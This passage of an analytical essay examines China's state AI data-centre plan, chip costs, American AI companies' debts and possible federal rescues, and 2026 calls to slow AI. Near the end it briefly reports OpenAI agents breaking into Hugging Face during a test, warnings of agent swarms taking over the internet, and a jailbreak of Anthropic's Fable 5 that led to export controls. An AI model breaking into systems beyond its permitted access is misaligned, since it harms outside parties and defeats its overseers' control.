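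On 9 June 2026 Bloomberg reported that the NDRC was drafting a plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) over five years on a national network of data centres. According to The Decoder's *Beijing's $295 billion AI buildout would require 80 percent domestic chips*, the carriers and other state companies would operate most of the centres. At least 80% of the technology, including AI chips, would come from Chinese suppliers. The money would come mainly from very long-term government bonds and state investment funds, with some bank loans and private capital. The Standard reported that the plan was still in early discussion and its details could change.

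Trivium China's *China's USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) objected that officials had already announced the sum in January 2025, when they predicted that new guidelines for data infrastructure would lead to roughly 2 trillion yuan of investment over five years. It also called the amount "peanuts". The sum comes to about $60 billion a year, while the largest American cloud companies were expected to invest $760 billion in 2026.

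Trivium is right about the size, although building costs less in China and the sum excludes Alibaba's and Tencent's own spending. Its other objection is weaker. In 2025 officials forecast total investment from all sources, whereas Bloomberg described a plan in which the state would borrow most of the money and set a quota for Chinese technology. Both could refer to the same 2 trillion, but only the plan would commit the government, which would have to repay the bonds.

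Officials have published other large figures since, and they cover different things.

| Date | Sum in yuan | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | About 2 trillion | Forecast of all investment in data infrastructure over five years |
| June 2026 (draft plan) | About 2 trillion, or at least 5 trillion with power supply | State-led network of data centres over five years |
| August 2026 | 4 trillion | Estimate of new direct investment in the computing network, 2026–30, mostly by companies |
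| September 2026 | 3.8 trillion | All information infrastructure, including telecom networks, 2026–30 |

Xinhua reported the August estimate, which the NDRC had passed on from an unnamed institution. The September figure is from the industry ministry's own five-year plan, described in Lianhe Zaobao's *中国拟有序部署十万卡级智算集群 加大国产晶片适配力度*. The ministry wants AI computing capacity to grow from 1,590 exaflops in 2025 to 9,800 in 2030, or about 44% a year. This target is cautious, since capacity had just grown by 177% in a year. An adviser to the ministry still warned against duplicate investment and idle equipment.

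### What Chinese chips cost

In 2025 the government issued guidance that new data centres receiving any state money should use only Chinese AI chips, according to Reuters. The quota in the 2026 draft is looser, perhaps because it also covers other equipment or because planners doubt Chinese factories can supply everything. James (2026), in *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid*, thought limited chip production could delay the 2028 timetable.

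Part of the difficulty is yield, the share of chips on a silicon wafer that work. A factory pays for the whole wafer however many chips work. Suppose a wafer costs 100,000 yuan and has room for 60 chips. If 60% of them work, each good chip costs about 2,800 yuan. If only 30% work, each costs about 5,600. Export controls keep Chinese factories from buying the most advanced chipmaking machines, so they need extra steps to make the finest features, and each extra step can spoil more chips.

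Memory is another bottleneck. An AI processor needs stacks of very fast memory beside it, or it spends much of its time waiting for data. South Korean and American companies make most of this memory, and the United States restricted its sale to China in December 2024. A Chinese manufacturer can therefore have good processors but lack the memory to finish them.

Users also complain about the software. Shi Tianhui, a co-founder of the Chinese company Qingcheng Jizhi, told reporters that domestic hardware was hard to use and inefficient. He said open-source programs run on Nvidia's chips within days, while many buyers of Chinese machines struggled to run them well. Huawei makes up for weaker chips by linking more of them together. One of its new systems joins 1,024 AI processors using more than 4,000 optical modules, according to UDN's *AI算力戰從晶片走向系統 阿里、華為等巨頭拚超節點*. This works, but the extra parts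 cost money and use electricity.

Rents give a rough comparison of costs. SMM's quotes from September 2026 are monthly rents for one complete server. The last column gives the share of an H100 server's work that each server must do to match its value for money.

| Server | Maker | Monthly rent in yuan | Work needed to match the H100 on cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | Nvidia | 82,500 | 100% |
| H800, a version made for China | Nvidia | 69,000 | 84% |
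| 910C | Huawei | 66,000 | 80% |
| H20, a weaker version made for China | Nvidia | 54,500 | 66% |
| 910B | Huawei | 20,000 | 24% |

If a 910C server did only 60% as much as an H100 server on some task, the customer would pay 66,000 / 0.6 = 110,000 yuan, a third more than the 82,500 yuan the same work costs on Nvidia's chips. If a server with the older 910B did a third as much as an H100 server, the work would cost only 60,000 yuan. How much the 910B does depends on the task, and it will do better at running a small model than at training a large one.

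The rental quotes come from different regions and contracts, so small price differences mean little. Policy also distorts the prices. Requiring state-funded centres to use Chinese chips raises the rent on those chips, and import limits raise the rent on Nvidia's.

The government offsets some of the cost with electricity subsidies. Since November 2025, data centres that use Chinese chips have been eligible for up to 50% off their power bills, enough to cover the extra electricity even if the chips used twice as much for the same work. But the discount can cover little else. For a server that draws 10 kilowatts, with electricity at 0.43 yuan per kilowatt-hour, the full discount is worth about 1,600 yuan a month, or 2.4% of the rent on a 910C. The Strategist takes the subsidies as further evidence of weak demand. That seems doubtful, since a government trying to fill empty data centres would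 also have subsidised the ones with Nvidia chips.

### The chips in Hong Kong

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. Nvidia designed weaker chips to stay within the limits, including the H800, but Washington tightened the rules in 2023 and ended H800 sales. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200, a more capable chip than the H100, to approved Chinese customers. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* lists the conditions set by a January 2026 rule: sales to China could not exceed half of those to American customers, an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and the chips carried a 25% tariff.

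Beijing then held up imports of Nvidia's H200 chips. In July officials reportedly told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could apply for a limited number to train models, possibly fewer than 200,000 in all, but should prefer Chinese chips for inference. The first licensed deliveries arrived in August. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that American licences allowed each company up to about 100,000 chips, but that most had to stay outside the mainland. By November several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, and about 600,000 remained in Hong Kong, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*.

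Those chips would fill 75,000 eight-chip servers. Even at the rent for the less capable H100, they would bring in

75,000 × 82,500 × 12 ≈ 74 billion yuan a year,

or about $11 billion. That is nearly a fifth of the yearly spending in the 2 trillion yuan plan. The true loss is smaller, since companies would have to pay Nvidia for the chips and so many new servers would push rents down. But it is a real loss, and scarcity shows in the unofficial market, where an H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan by the end of October, about three times as much as a year before.

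Beijing limited imports of Nvidia's chips while they were on sale, although a government that feared a cut-off might be expected to stockpile them. It probably did so because it cares more about having a Chinese chip industry in ten years than about having more computing next year. Huawei needs customers to pay for its next design, and programmers will not adapt their software to its chips while Nvidia's are easy to buy. On this reasoning, a large stock of H200s would do harm by reducing the pressure to switch to Chinese chips.

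The fear of a cut-off is well founded. In the earlier example of the continuation rule, officials had to guess at a 5% chance that foreigners would deny the country a capability, but Washington has denied China the best AI chips for years. On 16 November 2026 it moved to limit chip exports to foreign data centres that plan to give Chinese companies remote access. The next day Nvidia said, without giving a reason, that it was no longer shipping H200s and similar chips to China, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Beijing's refusal to let the chips in may well have contributed, so the halt does not by itself prove that American supply is unreliable.

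Chinese chips remove only some of the danger, though, because their makers still rely on foreign machines and memory.

### Strategy, local ambition and empty property

Local incentives explain the number and location of data centres better than strategy does. Officials gain politically when their province's economy grows, and building a data centre adds to that growth even if nobody uses it later. Shaanxi was not chosen as a hub but built 22 large data centres in the hope of becoming one. Guizhou, which was chosen, has not made a profit on its expansion despite heavy subsidies.

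The property slump left contractors and investors without better opportunities, so they turned to AI data centres. Some had no interest in computing and used AI projects to get cheap land or loans, or to buy subsidised electricity and sell it back to the grid at a higher price.

Data centres are also useful to the central government as consumers of electricity. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that the current five-year plan treats computing as a load to connect directly to clean power, and that Beijing seems to want western data centres to absorb surplus wind and solar energy. The Strategist reports that western regions still discard more than 30% of their renewable output at times. Using power that would otherwise be wasted costs the country almost nothing, even if the customer gets only a small discount. This is a better argument for building in the west than cheap tariffs, but it is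 unrelated to controlling AI.

None of these motives gives anyone a reason to insist on Chinese chips. A provincial governor would get the same growth from a data centre full of Nvidia servers, and probably more tenants. A property developer wants whichever chip rents best, and surplus solar power can run any of them. The requirement to use Chinese chips is therefore the best evidence of a strategic motive. The obvious alternative explanation is that it is meant to protect Huawei, which Bloomberg's analysts expected to gain most from the 2026 plan. The two motives are hard to separate, because a country that wants its own chips needs a company to make them.

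Beijing has tried to prune waste. It reviewed projects, required them to have buyers, and told provinces to stop copying one another. This suggests that it doesn't value every data centre for strategic reasons and is willing to write off past spending. It has accepted higher costs to support domestic chips, by requiring state-funded centres to use them, subsidising electricity and keeping out Nvidia's H200s.

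China has limited how much performance it will give up for independence from foreign chips. Officials let companies have some H200s for training, where Chinese chips are weakest, and asked them to use domestic chips for inference, where they lose less performance by doing so. Companies spending their own money have opted for Nvidia chips instead. In October Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of a less powerful Nvidia graphics card that American rules still allow, worth over $35 billion at list price.

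## American AI companies and the question of a federal rescue

Private companies own most of the AI computing in the United States, so the federal government has no single programme to continue or close. It may instead have to decide whether to cover the losses of companies that borrowed too much. Until recently the largest companies could pay for their computing with profits from their other businesses, but by December 2026 lenders were treating such losses as a real possibility.

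### Revenue and commitments

Much of the worry concerns OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, because other companies have borrowed heavily to build data centres for it. OpenAI's annualised revenue was $50 billion at the end of November 2026, about the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its internal forecast, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). The figures come from a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources, which Reuters could not immediately verify.

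Annualised revenue is a projection from current subscriptions and recent usage. OpenAI's actual third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, or $40 billion a year, according to Reuters' *OpenAI trails internal fourth-quarter revenue targets, WSJ reports*. A growing company's projection is always higher than its past revenue, so the difference is not suspicious in itself.

OpenAI has committed itself to about $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade and had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September. Suppose that all of the $750 billion is still to be paid, that the $130 billion is cash, and that revenue grows by 50% a year from $50 billion. From 2027 to 2030 OpenAI would then take in

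50 × (1.5 + 1.5² + 1.5³ + 1.5⁴) ≈ $609 billion.

Adding the cash gives $739 billion, so even at that rate the company would be about $11 billion short of paying for the computing, before spending anything on staff. Growth of 50% is plausible for a company that grew from $20 billion to $50 billion in about a year, but it would have to last four years, and revenue has been flat for the past two months.

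OpenAI is unlikely to run out of money soon. In a letter to its chief executive, Sam Altman, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) cites internal projections of a $40 billion loss in 2027 and no profit until 2030. At that rate, $130 billion would last just over three years. Warren also calculates that OpenAI would fall up to $300 billion short of the $1.4 trillion it had then promised to spend over eight years. She leaves out revenue before 2028 but assumes that all revenue from then on could be spent on computing, so the true gap could well be larger.

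Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, has higher revenue and much smaller losses, and has just raised $81 billion in the largest public offering ever. OpenAI's difficulties therefore don't show that customers won't pay for AI.

The companies that rent out computing are more precarious. Hindustan Times' *The AI industry’s gigantic debts are making investors nervous* (2026) reports that only two of the ten listed neoclouds, as specialists in this business are known, make a profit. Together the ten owe $100 billion, three times their annual revenue. Cloud companies, chipmakers, electricity utilities and others involved in the boom had borrowed nearly $850 billion in 2026, about four times as much as in 2023.

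Some of the demand for computing also comes from companies that invest in each other. Suppose a chipmaker buys $10 million of shares in a customer, which borrows another $20 million and spends it all on chips. The chipmaker reports sales of $30 million, although only $20 million came from outside. If the customer fails, the chipmaker loses both its investment and its next order. In April 2026 the IMF noted that AI companies relied increasingly on this circular financing, but thought its effect on financial stability "modest currently". According to Horowitz's opinion article *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem*, by October the IMF had counted fourteen such deals since 2023. They involved roughly $300 billion in shares and $650 billion in debt, and were linked to $1.4 trillion of promised future revenue.

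Whether American AI compute is uneconomic therefore depends on the company and the decision it faces. Existing data centres are mostly worth running, since computing was scarce in late 2026. It is much less certain that the next trillion dollars of construction will pay for itself, and some of the companies building may fail even if it does.

### The credit stress of November 2026

Lenders can insure themselves against a borrower's default by buying a credit default swap. Jacobs (2025), in *Oracle's credit risk is spiking*, reported that insuring $100 of debt owed by Oracle, OpenAI's main computing supplier, cost $1.25 a year in late November 2025. The price was $2.88 in October 2026, according to Reuters' *Cost of AI default insurance spikes as data centre confidence wobbles*, and reached $3.85 on 4 December. The highest price for Oracle's debt during the 2008 financial crisis was $1.98.

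For CoreWeave, the neocloud that worries investors most, the price on 25 November was $13.14. *KI-Schulden* (2026), a German article drawing on Reuters data, gives the corresponding probability of default within five years as 68%. Traders obtain such figures from the spread and an assumption about how much lenders would recover. If they recover 40 cents on the dollar, the usual assumption, the probability is roughly

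1 − e^(−5 × 0.1314 / 0.60) ≈ 67%.

If creditors recovered only 20 cents on the dollar, the same spread would imply a 56% chance of default. Sellers of this insurance also want to be paid for taking the risk, so the spread makes default look more likely than they believe it is. Few people trade these swaps, so a handful of deals can move the price.

Even if the probability is wrong, the stress does damage by raising the cost of borrowing. CoreWeave owed $46.9 billion at the end of September and paid $846 million in interest that quarter, or about 7.2% a year. Its bonds due in 2031 were yielding nearly 18% in late November. It has to repay $6.2 billion in 2027, according to *Die Aktien feiern, der Kreditmarkt warnt*. Refinancing that debt at 18% would cost about $1.1 billion a year in interest, compared with $450 million at its current average rate.

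Some of the rise has less alarming explanations. Jacobs reported that banks with large construction loans for Oracle's data centres were buying swaps to reduce their exposure, which raises the price even without new information about Oracle. In October Bloomberg's *AI Debt Spree Hammers Tech Debt as Traders Rush to Reprice Risk* attributed the pressure mainly to a market saturated with new debt, and noted that most of the big borrowers were profitable. Insurance on the debt of Alphabet, Google's parent company, cost only 94 cents per $100 in November, although that too was a record.

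Lenders also face a risk from contracts that let some customers withdraw if a data centre is a few months late, which would leave the lenders with a building and no tenant. Bloomberg's *Wall Street’s AI Debt Machine Is Starting to Choke on Supply* reports that one hedge fund turned down a deal for this reason, and that Oracle had sought to defer payments if a huge data centre in New Mexico was delayed.

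Oracle's shares fell 7.8% on 4 December, the day after the news of OpenAI's missed target. CNA's *Oracle's five-year CDS widens to new peak, bond yield hits record high* adds that S&P rated Oracle's debt one notch above junk. Oracle had said in November that its contract with OpenAI was fully funded. That means Oracle had raised the money to build, but it still depends on OpenAI to pay the rent.

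### From a backstop to shares

The argument about a rescue had begun a year earlier. In October 2025, OpenAI's head of global affairs asked the White House science office to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI servers and data centres (Lehane, 2025). He also asked for grants, loans and loan guarantees for manufacturers of equipment such as electrical transformers, but not for OpenAI's own data centres.

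On 5 November OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested in an interview that the government could provide "the backstop, the guarantee that allows the financing to happen". When the interviewer asked whether she meant a federal backstop for chip investment, she said "Exactly". The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, promised that there would be "no federal bailout of AI".

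Warren noticed that Altman had rejected guarantees for OpenAI's data centres but not for the industry. A guarantee for Oracle or CoreWeave would help OpenAI almost as much, since both borrow to build data centres for it. She wrote to Sacks on 18 November asking for a commitment not to prop up AI companies, and had received no reply when she wrote to Altman in January. She asked Altman what help OpenAI had requested, how much guarantees would reduce its interest payments, and whether it would share any resulting gains with taxpayers.

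Sacks also made his promise at an easy time, when no large company was about to fail, and the soft budget constraint suggests that it would be hard to keep if one were. In October 2026 the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was still playing down the danger. Dünya's *Yapay zekâ balonu tartışmasına ABD'den yanıt* reports that he told a closed conference for investors that AI companies should not be compared with Pets.com, a famous failure of the internet boom.

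Meanwhile the government had begun to acquire shares in technology companies. In August 2025 it took 9.9% of Intel, the American chipmaker, for $8.9 billion. IBTimes UK's *Trump Floats US Government Stake in NVIDIA* (2026) reports that $5.7 billion of this was grants already awarded to Intel but not yet paid, and the rest came from a programme for secure chips. Congress had not intended Intel to give up shares in return for the grants. Intel therefore gave up part of the company for little or no money beyond what it had already been promised.

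Intel's directors did not think they could refuse the deal. *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder* (Primack, 2026) describes board papers unsealed in a shareholder lawsuit. The papers record a government lawyer warning Intel's finance chief against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation", and advice that rejecting it would have consequences. They are Intel's version of events, and the full notes of the meetings remain sealed.

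By April 2026 the government's shares were worth $36 billion, a paper profit of $27 billion, according to Reuters' *Trump administration weighs taking Nvidia stake* (2026). The purchase had a strategic purpose, since the government's aims included supporting a critical industry and protecting jobs. But the profit seems to have encouraged President Trump to see such stakes as good business too.

In July 2026 Sam Altman reportedly discussed offering the US government 5% of OpenAI and suggested that other leading AI companies contribute similar stakes to a public fund. At OpenAI's latest valuation of $1.25 trillion, 5% would be worth $62.5 billion. The state would receive the shares and was not reported to be giving any money in return, so this was not a request for a rescue. But it would make a rescue more likely, because a government that let OpenAI fail would lose the value of its stake.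 In October Trump said that he might consider deals with OpenAI and Anthropic like the one with Intel, but ruled out nationalising them, according to Sen in *Trump Floats Potential US Government Stake in Nvidia?*.

In November Trump intervened at Nvidia. The board had removed its chief executive, Jensen Huang, over alleged misconduct, and reinstated him less than two weeks later after reported lobbying by the White House. Huang denied that Trump had pressured the directors. Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* (2026) reports that Trump argued America needed Huang to keep its lead over China, and said of a government stake in Nvidia that "maybe I should do it". Townhall's *Trump Pushes Federal Stake in Nvidia As Cabinet Official Warns Against It* (2026) reports that Bessent objected that the company did not need government aid. He was plainly right, since Nvidia had just raised its sales forecast.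 The government had also given Nvidia no grants that it could exchange for shares.

Common Dreams' *'Too Big to Fail'?* (2026) presents Huang's return as the first government bailout of the AI industry. "Bailout" is a stretch, because no public money was involved. But the episode does show that Trump was prepared to treat the management of one company as a national interest, and it will be harder for him to stay out if a similarly important company runs out of money.

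Congress may resist a rescue. House Democrats drafted a resolution in October against giving extra funds or "exceptional regulatory support" to companies that fail because of AI, according to Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself'*. Schiff (2026), in *No AI company is too big to fail*, called on Congress to rule out a taxpayer rescue, and the conservative Horowitz also argued against one. But a resolution does not bind a later Congress in a panic, and a president can provide some support without new legislation. The Intel purchase used money that Congress had already provided. Lehane's 2025 letter named two other sources, the Energy Department's loan office and the Defense Production Act, which lets the government support industries it considers vital to defence.

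### Who would bear the loss

"Bailout" covers measures that distribute losses very differently. Suppose a data centre costs 100, with 20 from shareholders and 80 from lenders. It fails, and a buyer pays 30 for it. Lenders have the first claim on the 30, so without government help they lose 50 and shareholders lose their 20. Government support changes who bears the total loss of 70, but not its size.

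| Government support | Private shareholders lose | Private lenders lose | Taxpayers lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 50 | 0 |
| Buys all the shares | 0 | 50 | 20 |
| Provides half the loans on equal terms | 20 | 25 | 25 |
| Guarantees all the loans | 20 | 0 | 50 |
| Gives a tax credit of 35% | 13 | 22 | 35 |

In the example, the tax credit reduces the private contribution to 65, split between shareholders and lenders in the same proportions as before. Taxpayers spend the 35 whether the data centre succeeds or fails. If the government takes shares instead, taxpayers can lose their whole stake but also gain if the company does well, as they have with Intel.

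A federal loan guarantee is tempting because it costs the government nothing at first. It helps even a borrower that never defaults, because it lowers the interest rate. Cutting the rate on a $10 billion loan from 12% to 5%, for example, would save the borrower $700 million a year. The government could charge a fee, but a fee that reflected the full risk would leave the borrower with a much smaller gain. Guarantees also give lenders less reason to check whether a data centre will have customers. Failure to check for demand left parts of China with many empty data centres.

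Purchases are harder to put in the table. Taxpayers lose nothing when the government buys computing it needs at the market price, but they do lose if it signs a long contract and the price falls, as in the Canadian example, or if it buys more than it can use in order to keep a supplier in business.

In *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer call a bill that the Senate passed in November a covert bailout, meaning help that props up troubled companies through looser rules instead of cash. The faster permits cost the Treasury almost nothing, though people who live near a data centre may have to put up with noise or higher electricity bills. Faster permits would help a developer whose customer can cancel if the building is late. But they don't give a company money to repay its debts, and they could even hurt existing data-centre owners by increasing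 supply. The label fits some of the paper's other examples better, such as the White House urging agencies to limit companies' liability for hacking, because there the victims bear more of the loss.

Owning shares could also affect how the government regulates. A state that owned 5% of every leading AI developer would lose money whenever it restricted their exports or enforced the safety accord they signed at the White House in September. It would have a financial reason to give less weight to D in the continuation rule.

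### OpenAI's case for strategic compute

On 26 May 2026 Lehane (2026) wrote to the leaders of Congress, asking them on security grounds to address a shortage of "strategic compute", which he defined as a dedicated and ready supply of chips, data centres, energy and technical operators for running the most advanced AI. His main argument was that AI models improve within months but new computing capacity takes much longer to build, so a government that waits until it needs a model will have nowhere secure to run it. Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory, could use OpenAI's o3 model because it already had a suitable supercomputer, Venado.

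This is a reasonable argument for the government to have some secure computers of its own, though it does little to justify rescuing a company. Lehane did not present it as a case for a rescue, and he named no sum and asked for no guarantee. OpenAI would still clearly benefit, since the government would use the computers to run models from OpenAI or its competitors.

Lehane compared strategic compute with the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, America's emergency stock of crude oil, but acknowledged that there were differences. The most important, besides the obsolescence of chips, is that computing is a service, so the hours a chip stands idle cannot be recovered. Lehane wanted the capacity to be "refreshable", which implies buying new chips regularly. In his 2025 letter he had made the same comparison for copper, aluminium and rare earths, which it suits better because a government can store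 metals for decades.

A reserve of computing power would have to be either spare machines or a right to use somebody else's. The second is cheaper. The federal government could pay cloud companies for priority in an emergency and let them serve ordinary customers the rest of the time. This might suit a sudden need to check thousands of civilian systems for a newly discovered flaw, but it would not suit the most secret work, which needs separate buildings and staff with security clearance.

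### How much the government needs

Lehane did not estimate how much computing defence and intelligence need. The White House had approved $9 billion for spy agencies to catch up on AI, according to a New York Times headline of 22 May that he cited. As a rough comparison, the largest American cloud companies were expected to invest about $760 billion in 2026. The $9 billion is about 1.2% of that, and the agencies may spend it over several years.

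In physical terms, OpenAI's 2025 letter put its Stargate data centres at $500 billion for 10 gigawatts, or $50 billion a gigawatt. At that price $9 billion would buy

9 / 50 = 0.18 gigawatts,

less than 2% of Stargate. Secure buildings probably cost more, so the agencies would get somewhat less. If the true need were ten times as large, it would still be only about an eighth of what the cloud companies invest in a year. The need to run models for defence cannot by itself justify saving the whole industry.

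A better argument for saving more of it is that the agencies need someone to go on developing models, and commercial customers currently pay for most of that work. If those customers disappeared, the government would have to pay for the training too or keep using ageing models. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3–5 billion, so five would cost $15–25 billion, plus researchers and electricity. That is a lot for a spy agency but not for the American government, and it is far less than the debts of the companies now building data centres. But the cost of competing rises quickly, and a state-funded laboratory might fall behind if China's private companies kept growing.

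### Two forecasts

One forecast is that rivalry with China makes the industry too important to fail. Trump defended Huang in these terms when Nvidia was in no financial danger, and officials could say the same about any large AI company. Investors would also put pressure on them, since most big mutual fund companies and insurers hold AI debt, according to The Business Times' *Cracks emerge in AI borrowing boom*. A government might rescue Oracle to protect pension savings but cite China as the reason.

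The two reasons call for different measures. Fear of a financial crisis is a reason to protect lenders, and it belongs in X, the cost of stopping, in the continuation rule. Fear of China belongs in V, since it is a reason to keep chips, engineers and models at work in the United States. Paying a failed company's bondholders does not directly raise V, because the chips are the same regardless of who owns the debt.

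The other forecast is that Washington can let companies fail because those assets will pass to new owners. The government let the enrichment company USEC go bankrupt and paid a national laboratory to maintain the centrifuges. Many internet companies failed after 2000, but the internet kept growing and some survivors became the most valuable companies in the world. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the richest technology companies to rescue the failures, according to Common Dreams. Those companies might buy the failed ones without being asked if the price were low enough.

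### What would keep running after a bankruptcy

Suppose a neocloud owes $50 billion at 8% interest. It earns $9 billion a year from renting out computing and spends $4 billion on electricity, staff and buildings, which leaves $5 billion. After paying $4 billion in interest, it has $1 billion left. But $6 billion of its debt falls due, nobody will refinance it, and the company files for bankruptcy.

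American law allows such a company to keep operating while a court holds off its creditors and they agree on a new plan. The creditors have no reason to switch anything off, because the data centres bring in $5 billion a year more than they cost to run. They might exchange the $50 billion of debt for $25 billion of new debt and all the shares. Interest would fall to $2 billion, which the company could easily pay, and most customers would notice little. The old shareholders would lose everything, and the lenders would lose perhaps a third of their money, depending on what the new shares were worth. No strategic capacity would disappear, so the government would have no strategic reason to intervene.

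If demand also collapsed and revenue fell to $3 billion, running everything would lose $1 billion a year even with no debt, and the new owners would close the worst sites. To keep all of the capacity open, the government could rent computing for an extra $1 billion a year. Saving the company would mean covering up to $50 billion of debt as well as the same yearly loss. The government could also buy the chips. At 30% of their original price, the spy agencies' $9 billion would buy equipment that had cost $30 billion, though some would soon be out of date.

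CoreWeave's arrangements suggest how a bankruptcy could go wrong. The company owns its chips but leases the buildings, typically for 15 years or more, and rents out the computing for shorter periods. A bankrupt company can usually abandon unwanted leases, so some of the building owners would fail to repay their own lenders. Different creditors may have claims on different chips, and moving a large cluster to another building could take months. Unfinished data centres would fare worst, because bankruptcy keeps only the sites that already earn money running, and nobody would have a reason to complete the others.

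If OpenAI went bankrupt, its suppliers would keep the chips, since it rents most of its computing, but they would lose their largest customer. Rents would fall as they looked for other tenants, which would hurt Oracle's lenders but help everyone who needs computing. The models would survive as files that a buyer could copy within hours. Microsoft already has rights to OpenAI's intellectual property. A government laboratory with a model on its own machine could keep using it if its licence allowed, but would receive no improvements.

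The staff would be the hardest part of a bankrupt AI company to preserve. According to Warren, OpenAI's employees received an average of $1.5 million each in shares, which bankruptcy would make worthless. Many would leave within weeks, most of them probably for Anthropic, Google or Meta. The federal government could block a sale to a Chinese buyer, but it could not make the researchers stay together. Their skills would remain in the United States, but any model they were training might be finished much later or never.

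If one developer failed, its American competitors would continue, and the country might lose little or none of its lead. If several failed in the same year, nobody would have the money to buy their assets or hire their researchers, and the forecast that capacity passes to new owners would look much weaker. Even then, the government could buy chips and pay for a training programme without repaying earlier investors. Rescuing the companies would be quicker to arrange, which matters a good deal in a panic. The government could make a rescue less tempting by deciding in advance which models it may keep using if their developer fails and which data centres would have to give it priority.

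## How governments answered the calls of 2026 to slow AI

In 2026, many people inside AI companies asked Washington to help slow the companies down, while lenders wondered whether it would rescue them. In the continuation rule, such safety-motivated pressure raises D, the harm a state counts against a programme. Neither Washington nor Beijing ordered anyone to slow the training of AI models in response. Washington did hold back two companies' models for a few weeks in the summer, but that was before most of the calls came.

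### What slowing down would cost a state

A government that wanted to slow AI could slow the training of new models, delay their release, or cap the computing power available for them.

If developers train fewer large models, or start later, the state saves money at first but goes without better models. Most of its loss is strategic value (V), and the loss grows if a rival keeps training.

Delaying release mainly costs revenue. Suppose a new model would bring its developer an extra $10 billion a year. Holding it back for 19 days costs

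$10 billion × 19 / 365 ≈ $520 million.

A government that owned shares in the developer would bear part of this itself. The state keeps nearly all the strategic value, because its own agencies can still use the finished model. It may gain some, since foreign companies cannot copy a model they cannot reach. Developers can train a model on a stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation. On 8 September three American security agencies accused Alibaba, DeepSeek and other Chinese developers of extracting billions of tokens from American models, according to The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation groundless and said that many AI companies use distillation.

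A cap on compute restricts both training new models and running existing ones, so the state loses revenue as well as strategic value. The loss also lasts longest, because data centres take years to build once the cap ends. But a cap is the easiest of these limits for another country to check. A large data centre is visible from space and uses a lot of electricity, whereas outsiders can see little when a company delays a training run.

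### Who asked, and who paused

On 28 July, 1,134 employees of the leading AI companies, including some chief executives and chief scientists, published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They asked Washington to support international work on the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, pointed out that they wanted a way to slow down later and were not asking anyone to do so yet.

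Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had made a more immediate request on 10 June. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that he wrote that the government should have the legal power to block dangerous releases. On 12 September he went further and argued for a global slowdown. He predicted that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, could take over the internet unless researchers agreed to slow down. He said a slowdown would need China's cooperation, but he also wanted to keep the restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, which in effect cap that country's compute.

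In Congress, Democratic representative Yassamin Ansari called on lawmakers to "pause advanced AI development with urgency" and ban artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. She was reposting a 22 November essay by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who found it hard to imagine people keeping control of such a system, according to VOA.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the companies as unable to slow down alone, because each would lose ground to the others. Even so, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).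 In September OpenAI again paused training of its latest models until it had better safeguards, the Associated Press reported.

No state ordered any of these pauses. The break-in shows the limits of delaying release, because OpenAI's agents did the damage during a test, not while a customer was using them.

### The models Washington held back

Washington did restrict two companies' models in June, though it used a legal order in one case and only a request in the other.

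On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone to be sure of complying.

A jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, prompted the US government's directive to suspend access to Fable 5. Fable 5 is a public version built on Mythos 5, a more capable system for cybersecurity, and officials apparently feared that the jailbreak exposed the underlying system. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had seen the technique find only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. It warned that applying the same standard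 to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The company still wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June. In return, Anthropic promised to look for security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious use. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* mentions anonymous claims that officials had worried about a group linked to China using the jailbreak. Some commentators thought the government lifted the controls because foreign competitors could catch up while a leading American model was unavailable. Neither explanation is official. Fable 5 began to return on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

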